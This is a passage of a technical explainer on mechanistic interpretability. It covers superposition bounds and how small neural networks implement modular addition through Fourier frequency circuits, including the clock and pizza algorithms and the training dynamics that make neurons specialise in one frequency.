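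The construction of Hänni and colleagues seems to beat this bound. With all pairs included, $N$ is about $d^2/2$, so a width of $\sqrt d$ is on the order of $N^{1/4}$, far below $\sqrt N$. The two results answer different questions:

| Question | Width |
|---|---|
| How many dimensions can store $N$ yes-or-no features, with a fixed number active? | order of $\log N$ is enough |
| How many neurons make all pairwise ANDs of $d$ separate inputs readable? | order of $\log^8 d$ is enough |
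| And if the inputs are already in superposition? | about $\sqrt d$ is enough, up to logarithms |
| How many neurons does an architecture need if its weights must be able to produce any ordered list of $N$ ANDs? | at least order of $\sqrt{N \log N}$ |

Computing the ANDs of all pairs is one fixed task, so the network needs no weights to specify which ANDs to compute or where to put them. The selection happens later, through a separate set of reading weights for each pair, and the layer's width does not include those weights. In Adler and Shavit's problem, the network itself must encode the selection. Shi and colleagues point out that thresholding an approximate reading at one half already gives an exact bit, so the difference between approximate and exact answers does not explain the gap.

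Layers in a deep network also take earlier layers' results as inputs, so small reading errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with correcting layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is only a proof sketch. Adler and Shavit's layers produce exact results, so they can be stacked without accumulating errors.

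Neither construction shows that training would find these weights. However, Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random networks already make all pairwise ANDs readable, which Adler and Shavit take as a sign that such circuits may occur naturally. The result also weakens a common form of evidence, because a probe that reads "A and B" from a layer may have found something that a random layer would also contain. Showing that a trained network uses the AND requires changing that feature and measuring the effect on the output.

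### What real networks might do differently

Elhage and colleagues noted several ways in which real networks resemble their models. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as one would expect if later layers detect rarer things. In their absolute-value network, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. Language-model neurons can look similar, with a clear meaning at their strongest activations and a mixture of meanings at weaker ones. These resemblances don't establish superposition, because other mechanisms would also produce some of them, including mechanisms that make neurons polysemantic in layers with more dimensions than features. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the polytopes would.

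In toy models, whether and how a feature is represented depends on how often it is active, how much it matters to the loss and which other features accompany it. These quantities are unknown for a real language model because nobody has a list of its features. Without them, we cannot use the phase diagrams to predict whether a given layer packs in more features than it has dimensions, or whether a wider layer would stop doing so. The training objective also matters. Changing the loss changed the solution learned by one small network that had seemed to compute more ReLU functions than it had neurons, though researchers still dispute whether it was really doing so.

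Almost all of these results assume that features are sparse, but the frequency channels of a network that adds modulo $p$ are not sparse at all.

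## How do networks use several frequencies to add modulo a number?

In a network that adds modulo $p$, each frequency channel produces a score for every possible answer, and the summed scores separate the right answer from the others more clearly than the scores from any single frequency do.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues discovered this algorithm by reverse-engineering small transformers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, have attention layers that mix information from different positions in the input, using weights that depend on the input. Gromov gave explicit formulas for weights that solve the same task in a simpler two-layer network (*Grokking modular arithmetic*, 2023).

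### The algorithm

The network receives two residues, $a$ and $b$. Its last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer $c$, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction. Write $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for the angle between successive residues at frequency $k$. For each frequency in use, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Place both residues on a circle, at $(\cos\omega a, \sin\omega a)$ and $(\cos\omega b, \sin\omega b)$.
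2. Form the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$
3. Score each answer by how well its own angle matches:
$$\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c = \cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The circle takes care of the modulus, since adding $p$ to a number takes it round a whole number of times and back to the same point. Summing over the set $K$ of frequencies in use gives the total score

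$$S(c) = \sum_{k \in K} \cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big).$$

Every term equals 1 at the correct answer and at most 1 elsewhere. The first and third steps only require weights that contain the right cosines and sines. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies for the observation that trained networks place residues on circles in both their input and output weights. The second step multiplies quantities that depend on different inputs, so it needs a nonlinearity.

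### A worked example with seven residues

Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. There are three distinct frequencies, since $k$ and $7-k$ give the same cosine.

| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1 and 2 together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
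| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, but its margin over the best wrong answer is only about 0.38, because 1 and 3 are next to 2 on the circle. Frequency 2 puts the residues in a different order, which moves 1 and 3 away from 2. Together the two frequencies give a margin of about 1.60. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores exactly $-\tfrac12$ and the margin is 3.5. For any odd $p$, using all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies gives a margin of $p/2$.

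Margins matter because the network turns its logits into probabilities with softmax, which makes an answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. For $p = 59$, a single frequency gives a margin of about 0.006, so the network would have to multiply its logits by about 176 to make the right answer $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the next most probable answer. All 29 frequencies together give a margin of 29.5.

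### How neurons form the products

A neuron adds its inputs before applying its nonlinearity, so it can't multiply $\cos\omega a$ by $\cos\omega b$ directly. Gromov's network gets the product by squaring a sum. A neuron with frequency $k$ receives $\cos\alpha + \cos\beta$, where $\alpha = \omega a + \varphi_1$ and $\beta = \omega b + \varphi_2$. The phases $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ shift the two waves. Squaring gives

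$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2\alpha + \tfrac12\cos 2\beta + \cos(\alpha-\beta) + \cos(\alpha+\beta).$$

The last term depends on $a + b$, as required. The neuron passes its output to answer $c$ with weight $\cos(\omega c + \varphi_3)$, and the product of this weight with the last term contains

$$\tfrac12\cos\!\big(\omega(a+b-c) + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3\big).$$

If $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$, the phases drop out of the signal, so every neuron with this frequency contributes the same signal. The unwanted terms still contain a phase, so they largely cancel across many neurons with random phases, while the signals add up. Extra neurons in this construction repeat the same frequencies with new phases, which improves the cancellation. In the networks that Gromov trained, $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ clustered tightly around zero, and the trained phases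 cancelled the errors better than random ones. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports the same phase rule in networks trained on a generalised version of the task.

Squaring simplifies the algebra, but most networks use ReLUs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that when $p$ is an odd prime and the phases are independent and random, the probability that a ReLU network with these weights gives the correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

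The clearest example of trained weights comes from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a network with 512 ReLU neurons trained on all 529 pairs of inputs for $p = 23$. Each neuron's input and output weights followed cosines of a single frequency almost perfectly, and together the neurons covered all eleven frequencies. The network applies the same weights to both inputs, so each neuron has one input phase $\varphi$, and Gromov's rule implies an output phase of $2\varphi$. The trained neurons closely matched this rule. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and all the neurons had similar magnitudes. He, Wang and colleagues attribute the single frequencies to competition during training, which the next section covers, but *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*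 (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on one frequency.

To see how the neurons cancel one another's errors, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a square. One neuron's contribution to the logit of $c$ is then proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos\omega(a+b-c) + 2\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi) + \cos\!\big(\omega(a+b+c) + 4\varphi\big)\Big].$$

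The first term in the brackets is the signal and the other two are errors. Three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to remove both errors. Their values of $2\varphi$ are a third of a turn apart, as are their values of $4\varphi$, and three cosines of equal amplitude spaced this way sum to zero. In the trained network, dozens of neurons per frequency approximately remove the errors. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which each neuron is biased but the biases differ.

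The factor in front contains no phase, so it does not cancel. Multiplying it by the signal gives

$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c) + \tfrac14\cos\omega(2a-c) + \tfrac14\cos\omega(2b-c).$$

Summed over all frequencies, the last two terms produce false peaks at the answers $2a$ and $2b$. With $p = 23$, $a = 3$ and $b = 8$, the correct answer, 11, scores 10.5 in units that depend on the size of the weights. The answers 6 and 16 score 4.75 each, and all others score −1. Because the correct answer still scores highest, larger weights push its probability towards 1. When the two inputs have separate phases, as in Gromov's construction, the last two terms contain $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$, so the false peaks cancel too.

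He and colleagues found that the trained network hardly depends on the ReLU. They replaced it with other functions after training, without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$, $x^4$, $x^8$ and the exponential, but fell to about 4% with $x$ and $x^3$, which is what guessing among 23 answers would achieve. The sum of two cosines with the same phase is a multiple of $\cos\theta$, where $\theta = \omega(a+b)/2 + \varphi$, and the network needs a wave in $2\theta$. Squaring produces this wave, since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta$, but cubing produces only waves in $\theta$ and $3\theta$, since $\cos^3\theta = \tfrac34\cos\theta + \tfrac14\cos3\theta$. The ReLU equals $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12|x|$, and when the phases are evenly spread, the linear half cancels across neurons and the absolute value produces the wave in $2\theta$.

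### Clocks and pizzas

The factor that depends on $a - b$ also distinguishes two proposed circuits. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with $p = 59$. Some had standard attention, which can multiply quantities from the two inputs because its weights depend on the input. Others had constant attention, which combines the two embeddings (the lists of numbers that the network learns for each residue) with fixed, equal weights. They concluded that the networks with standard attention use the algorithm above, which they call the clock, and that those with constant attention use another, which they call the pizza.

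The pizza circuit starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b,\ \sin\omega a + \sin\omega b\big) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

Pairs of numbers with the same modular sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 5 add to 6, as do 2 and 4, and both midpoints lie towards three o'clock. The hours 7 and 11 also add to 6 modulo 12, but their midpoint lies towards nine o'clock, on the same line across the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle makes these opposite directions coincide, so each sum has a single direction.

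Absolute values can do the doubling approximately, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLUs can build absolute values. The two circuits therefore predict different logits at each frequency:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\omega(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The pizza method works poorly when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish these pairs even though their sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two residues are exactly opposite, but some come close. For $p = 59$ and frequency 1, inputs that differ by 29 give a signal at only 2.7% of full strength. At frequency 2, the same inputs nearly coincide, and the signal is at 99.9%. Using several frequencies therefore helps a pizza network with these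 inputs as well as with the margin.

To compare the circuits, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network's embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of inputs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a - b$, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%. The standard network was right on every input with three circles, and its accuracy with one did not depend on $a - b$. For each isolated circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

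Zhong and colleagues also proposed two summary measures. The first is how much the correct answer's logit varies among inputs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to how much it varies across all inputs. A low value means that the difference determines most of the variation. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. The second measures how similarly small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that combines its two embeddings with equal weights has almost symmetric gradients regardless of what it has learned. Zhong and colleagues used it only to rule out the clock and relied on the first measure to identify the pizza.

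They then trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. As the share of standard attention rose, the measures switched quite sharply from pizza-like to clock-like values, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Some networks may combine the two circuits, using different circles in different ways.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work. Some of them may still use frequencies, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other can produce looping curves.

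### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the ReLU layer doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. They studied constant-attention transformers with $p = 59$ and 512 neurons, and showed that each group of neurons with the same frequency approximates an integral. Apart from the pizza factor, a neuron with phase $\varphi$ contributes

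$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi).$$

This is the height of a curve at the point $\varphi$. The neuron's weights set the width of a rectangle, and adding up the neurons gives the approximate area under the curve. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

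To see why, substitute $\theta = \omega(a+b)/2 + \varphi$. The second factor becomes $\cos(2\theta - \omega(a+b-c))$, which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry, and the cosine part gives $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ times the integral of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos2\theta$, which is $\tfrac23$. The substitution works because the output phase is doubled, and the sum approximates the integral well because the phases are spread around the circle.

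The phases don't have to be very evenly spaced. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the gaps between adjacent phases at one frequency averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what independent random phases would give. But the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5% at each of the network's four main frequencies.

Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the network on every input. The limits were between 48% and 70%, far above the true errors but low enough to show that the weights contain the structure the explanation describes. To check that the result was not specific to one network, they trained 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights shared a main frequency, ignoring neurons whose largest component was a constant.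 Of the main frequencies in those 100 networks, 82% had measured errors below 10%. The explanation therefore fits most of the networks but only partly accounts for a substantial minority.

One result looked inconsistent with the pizza. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the full logits of the main network, and the pizza formula only 86%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the order reversed, with 99% for the pizza and 85% for the clock. They traced the discrepancy to weaker waves at twice each neuron's main frequency. Averaging the embeddings at the doubled frequency already gives the full angle of the sum, and with the phases that the network had learned, these waves add a term proportional to

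$$-\cos\omega(a-b)\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, $\cos\omega(a-b)$ is close to −1, so the extra term supports the correct answer where the pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these doubled frequencies as extra circles in the embeddings, but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. Yip and colleagues found that the doubled frequencies change the logits enough to make a pizza network look like a clock. A good fit to the clock formula therefore does not show that a network multiplies its inputs as a clock does.

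### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer networks all carry out one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, a number's remainders modulo pairwise coprime factors determine its remainder modulo their product. For example, since $91 = 7 \times 13$, a number that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13 must leave remainder 10 modulo 91. Each of these two conditions defines a coset, and 10 is the only residue modulo 91 that lies in both.

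A prime modulus has no useful cosets, but each cosine still picks out an approximate coset, a group of residues that are close together on its circle. In the worked example with $p = 7$, frequency 1 gives positive scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3. Frequency 2 arranges the residues in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 and gives positive scores to the neighbours 5, 2 and 6. Frequency 3 gives positive scores to 4, 2 and 0. Only the correct answer, 2, is in all three groups.

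How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues treat the logits as a sum of $r$ cosines with frequencies drawn at random, as in the formula for $S(c)$. They prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta r$ if

$$r > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin above $0.1r$ when $p = 59$, and thirteen are enough when $p$ is a million. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to $\log p$. The exact theorem splits a modulus $p$ into at most $\log_2 p$ factors, since each factor is at least 2.

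The result gives the number of frequencies that is enough for a good margin. A single frequency can always get the right answer when $p$ is prime, since its score is highest at $c = a + b$, but the margin may be tiny. With a modulus of a million and any two frequencies, some wrong answer must score within 0.00004 of the right one, by a pigeonhole argument. By the same argument, a margin proportional to $r$ requires the number of frequencies to grow at least as fast as $\log p$.

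McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction on multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers) and on transformers with both kinds of attention, each with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, across prime and composite moduli of very different sizes. Each first-layer neuron was close to a single wave in each input, and in many perceptrons, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in $a + b$, which the simpler fit left out. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as one would expect if they benefit from the same structure as the exact theorem.

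The logarithmic count does not hold for perceptrons with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every available frequency. The network that He and colleagues trained, for example, used all eleven. Adding either a learned embedding or another layer cuts the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why, and their theorem does not predict this drop, because more frequencies always allow a larger margin. The theorem also doesn't specify how many neurons each frequency needs.

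The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem also has limits. In the exact theorem, each remainder gives only part of the answer. For example, knowing a number modulo 7 leaves 13 possibilities modulo 91. With a prime modulus, every frequency already determines the whole answer, and further frequencies only make the choice clearer. "Intersecting approximate cosets" therefore describes how the scores combine, but the network is not dividing the problem into smaller independent ones. The description also fits networks that form their products in different ways and fail on different inputs, so it isn't enough to identify which circuit a network contains.

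A follow-up with the same two lead authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and argues that standard attention does not produce clocks in practice. The team grouped each network's first-layer neurons by frequency and studied each group's activations before the ReLU. If every neuron applies the same phase to both inputs, these activations depend on only two numbers, $\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega a + \sin\omega b$. Plotted over all inputs, they fill a disc, as expected for a pizza circuit. If the two phases are independent, the activations depend on all four cosines and sines and form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface.

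Networks with standard attention produced the disc. In one such network, which Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of a clock, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance, as they did in a released pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases in the two kinds of transformer had almost the same distribution. The torus appeared only in perceptrons that received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened projection of the torus and conclude that all these networks use the same family of representations.

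The finding casts serious doubt on the original account of the clock, in which attention computes the angle of the sum before the ReLU layer, but it does not explain everything that Zhong and colleagues measured. The doubled frequencies that make a pizza's logits look clock-like sit on separate circles in the embeddings, so keeping only one circle should have removed them. In that test, the standard network's accuracy still did not depend on $a - b$. Learned attention therefore seems to change something that the shape of the disc does not capture.

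On the disc, nearly opposite inputs land close to the centre and barely activate the neurons of that frequency, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for those inputs. On the torus, no input lies near the centre, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that each group of neurons responded about equally to all pairs. Removing a frequency should therefore hurt performance on some pairs much more than others in a network with a disc, and more evenly across pairs in a network with a torus.

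## Does each neuron carry one frequency or several?

Most of the trained neurons in the last section follow a single frequency, although their networks use several. Networks of this size usually have enough room that frequencies don't have to share directions, but the frequencies stay on separate neurons mostly because of how training works.

### How much room do frequencies need?

Each frequency channel takes two dimensions, so $F$ frequencies need $2F$ dimensions for all their directions to be perpendicular. Five frequencies therefore need only ten dimensions of a 128-dimensional embedding and do not need to overlap. The full set of frequencies for a prime modulus $p$ takes $p-1$ dimensions, so 128 dimensions can hold every frequency without overlap for any prime up to 127.

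Would overlap pay in a narrower layer? The following is an argument and not an experimental result. Frequency channels lack the sparsity that makes packing cheap in the toy models, and kurtosis makes the comparison exact. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, sharing a dimension lowers the loss only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3. Over all residues of a prime modulus above 3, the cosine of a frequency has a mean square of $\tfrac12$ and a mean fourth power of $\tfrac38$, which gives a kurtosis of

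$$\frac{3/8}{(1/2)^2} = 1.5.$$

That is well on the wrong side of the threshold. The model assumes independent features, but the frequencies are only uncorrelated, so the calculation is suggestive rather than a proof. For linear decoders the loss is certain, because the limit from the opening section requires only uncorrelated features of equal variance. With $p = 23$, the eleven frequencies have 22 coordinates, so compressing them into 16 dimensions would lose at least six coordinates' worth of variance, or 27% of the total.

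A second argument is that the count means little without a restriction on the decoder, since for prime $p$ an unrestricted one can compute every frequency from a single circle. It needn't even be complicated, because the doubled frequency is a quadratic function of the original one:

$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1, \qquad \sin 2\theta = 2\sin\theta\cos\theta.$$

For $p = 23$, a layer that holds a single circle has packing degree 1 under a linear decoder and 11 under an unrestricted decoder. The linear decoder gets an $R^2$ of zero for each of the other ten frequencies.

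A layer can keep its feature directions perpendicular and still mix features on every neuron, as in the rotated code, so none of this establishes how many features each neuron carries.

### A race inside each neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues followed what happens to them in the version of their network that squares its inputs, starting from small weights. For each frequency $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the size of that frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, and let $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ be the two phases. The important quantity is the misalignment $D_k = 2\varphi_k - \psi_k$, which is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase, as the addition circuit requires. Early in training,

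$$\frac{dA_k}{dt} \approx 2p\,A_kB_k\cos D_k, \qquad \frac{dB_k}{dt} \approx p\,A_k^2\cos D_k,$$

while $D_k$ itself moves towards zero.

These equations contain no other frequency, so the "competition" that He and colleagues describe is a race in separate lanes. The gap between the runners widens because growth depends on the product of two sizes. Take a frequency that is already aligned, with $A_k = \sqrt2\,B_k$. Then $B_k$ grows at the rate $2pB_k^2$, and the solution is

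$$B_k(t) = \frac{B_k(0)}{1 - 2p\,B_k(0)\,t}.$$

If one frequency starts 10% larger than another, the smaller grows only tenfold in the time the larger grows a hundredfold, so the ratio between them rises from 1.1 to 11.

Whether a frequency comes to dominate a neuron depends on its initial misalignment $D_k$ as well as its initial size. A frequency with $D_k$ beyond 90 degrees shrinks at first and grows only after its phases have rotated into closer alignment. In the experiments, the dominant frequency usually started with a comparatively large size and a small misalignment. The proof covers the simpler case where all frequencies start at the same size, and shows that the least misaligned one dominates with high probability. Alignment happens early. With equal starting sizes, the sine of the misalignment has fallen 14-fold by the time the output weights have doubled.

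Because the starting weights are random, different neurons end up with different frequencies, and 512 neurons are more than enough to cover all eleven. The network needs this variety to reach a low loss. In networks that He et al. built by hand with 128 neurons of fixed size, the average loss was 1.64 when every neuron had the same frequency, 0.029 with four frequencies, and about $10^{-14}$ with all eleven.

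Competition between frequencies during training leaves the weaker ones in each neuron small but not absent, and weight decay removes them. He et al. trained another network on three quarters of the input pairs with strong weight decay. This setting produces grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to answer unseen cases correctly. By the end of memorisation, at about step 2,200, each neuron had a leading frequency with noise at the others. The leading frequency then kept growing while weight decay pruned the rest, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force, and the remaining frequencies were pruned slowly.

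Other theories also predict single-frequency neurons, but without this race. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) covers sums of any number of inputs and describes the solution, not how training reaches it. In a wide enough network, every neuron has one frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. For four inputs and $p = 47$, 2,944 neurons are enough, and a trained network of that width had the predicted form. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a quadratic network whose inputs are shifted copies of one fixed pattern. The network learns the pattern's frequencies one after another, strongest first, and each neuron ends up with one frequency.

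*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* trains a single ReLU neuron on the full addition table without weight decay. Fourier structure can still appear in the weights, but nothing forces the neuron to keep only one frequency. The setup differs from the work of He and colleagues, whose theory uses a different activation function and whose experiment relied on weight decay for the pruning. The counterexample shows that the task alone does not make a neuron specialise, but the race could still explain specialisation in wider networks trained in the usual way.

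### Why frequencies and not some other basis?

The race equations start by splitting the weights into frequencies, which assumes that this is the right way to decompose them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the frequencies from the training data. Its central object is a table, one for each value $x$ of the first input, that gives the probability of each pair of second input $y$ and answer $z$. In modular addition $z$ is always $y + x$, so the table is $1/p$ times a shift matrix $S_x$, which moves every entry of a list by $x$ places.

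These tables enter the leading terms of the gradient when the weights are small. Shifting by $x$ and then by $y$ is the same as shifting by $x + y$, in either order, so all the shift matrices commute and have a common set of eigenvectors. To find them, suppose that a shift by one place multiplies a list $q$ by a number $\lambda$:

$$q(y+1) = \lambda\, q(y).$$

After $p$ shifts the list is back where it started, so $\lambda^p = 1$, and $q(y)$ must be proportional to $e^{2\pi i r y/p}$ for some whole number $r$. These are the Fourier frequencies, and nobody had to assume them. Write $\hat u_r$, $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$ for the amounts of frequency $r$ in a neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights. The training equations then separate:

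$$\frac{d\hat u_r}{dt} \approx C\,\hat w_r\,\overline{\hat v_r} - \lambda_{\mathrm{wd}}\,\hat u_r,$$

with matching equations for $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$. Here $C$ is a constant, the bar denotes the complex conjugate and $\lambda_{\mathrm{wd}}$ is the strength of weight decay.

Adding weight decay to the earlier competition between frequencies changes the outcome. If the three amounts are aligned and have the same size $x$, the equation reduces to $dx/dt = Cx^2 - \lambda_{\mathrm{wd}}x$, so $x$ grows only when it exceeds $\lambda_{\mathrm{wd}}/C$. A frequency that starts below this threshold decays, and if all of a neuron's frequencies start below it, the whole neuron decays toward zero. He and colleagues emphasise that weight decay prunes the losing frequencies late in training, but in this account it also determines at the start which neurons take part.

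The measurements fit this account. In a network with 2,000 hidden neurons and $p = 113$, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero, and the neurons whose weights grew each carried close to a single frequency. A more direct test compared the simplified equations with real training from the same starting weights, for 50 neurons and $p = 7$. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. This is a fairly easy test because $p = 7$ allows only three frequencies, but random guessing would be right only a third of the time.

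The method also makes predictions about other operations. For bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the common eigenvectors are Hadamard vectors, whose positive and negative entries have equal magnitude, and trained neurons converged to them. So a neuron specialises in whichever components the task's symmetry separates, which for modular addition are frequencies.

Both accounts describe early training, when weights are small, and depend on the activation function having a quadratic term near zero. A ReLU has a corner at zero, so neither derivation applies to it directly, although ReLU networks develop the same pattern.

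### A network that mixed its frequencies

One small network did not separate its frequencies, according to a single forum post from 2023. The network had a bilinear layer, which multiplies weighted sums of its inputs together instead of applying a ReLU. Its embedding had four columns, so each residue had four coordinates. The network used two frequencies, which fit exactly into four dimensions, yet each column contained both. The weights of the bilinear layer were all close to 1 or −1, and rounding them to those values improved the loss.

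The post's author recovered the pure frequencies by multiplying the embedding by a matrix that is its own inverse. Multiplying the bilinear weights by the same matrix cancels the change, so the network computes exactly what it did before. An example of such a matrix is

$$M = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} H & H \\ H & -H \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{with}\quad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so that } M^2 = I.$$

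$M$ turns the pure coordinates $(\cos\omega_1 a, \sin\omega_1 a, \cos\omega_2 a, \sin\omega_2 a)$ into mixed ones, each a sum or difference of all four, and applying $M$ again recovers the originals. The same matrix explains the odd-looking bilinear weights. A unit reads $\cos\omega_1 a$ from the pure embedding with weights $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, but from the mixed embedding with weights $\tfrac12(1, 1, 1, 1)$. For $\sin\omega_1 a$, the mixed weights are $\tfrac12(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Mixing thus turns sparse weights into weights of equal size and varying sign. After unmixing, the bilinear weights in the real network became sparse too.

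The post calls this a kind of superposition, but in the terms used here it is multiplexing without superposition, because the feature directions stay perpendicular. It is a four-dimensional analogue of the code rotated by 45 degrees.

According to the post, training prefers the mixture because it magnifies the network's signal more. Once the right answer has the highest logit, scaling up the logits further reduces cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, so a larger signal helps. Weight decay limits the size of the weights. If no single weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, a matrix of ones and minus ones magnifies the signal most. Applying the four-by-four version twice multiplies the signal by four, while applying the identity matrix leaves it unchanged.

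This explanation has a gap, because ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, not the largest weight. The matrix 2I, like the matrix of ones and minus ones, multiplies the signal by four when applied twice, and the squared entries of each matrix sum to 16. More generally, rotating the embedding and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the total penalty unchanged, so this kind of weight decay allows mixing but does not favour it. A bias towards mixing would have to come from something that treats weights individually, such as an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately.

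Embedding columns also differ from ReLU neurons because an embedding has no privileged basis. The post's reason not to expect pure frequencies in an embedding's raw columns is therefore no reason to expect the same mixture in ReLU neurons.

### Square waves in ReLU networks

A neuron with one dominant frequency need not have cosine-shaped weights. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and $p = 97$ on 30% of the input pairs. Most neurons had input weights close to a square wave, with one positive level, one negative level and intermediate values only where the sign changed. In each of these neurons, both sets of input weights and the output weights had the same dominant frequency, and the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the input phases. The remaining neurons had no clear frequency, and silencing them changed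 accuracy by 0.04 percentage points on average.

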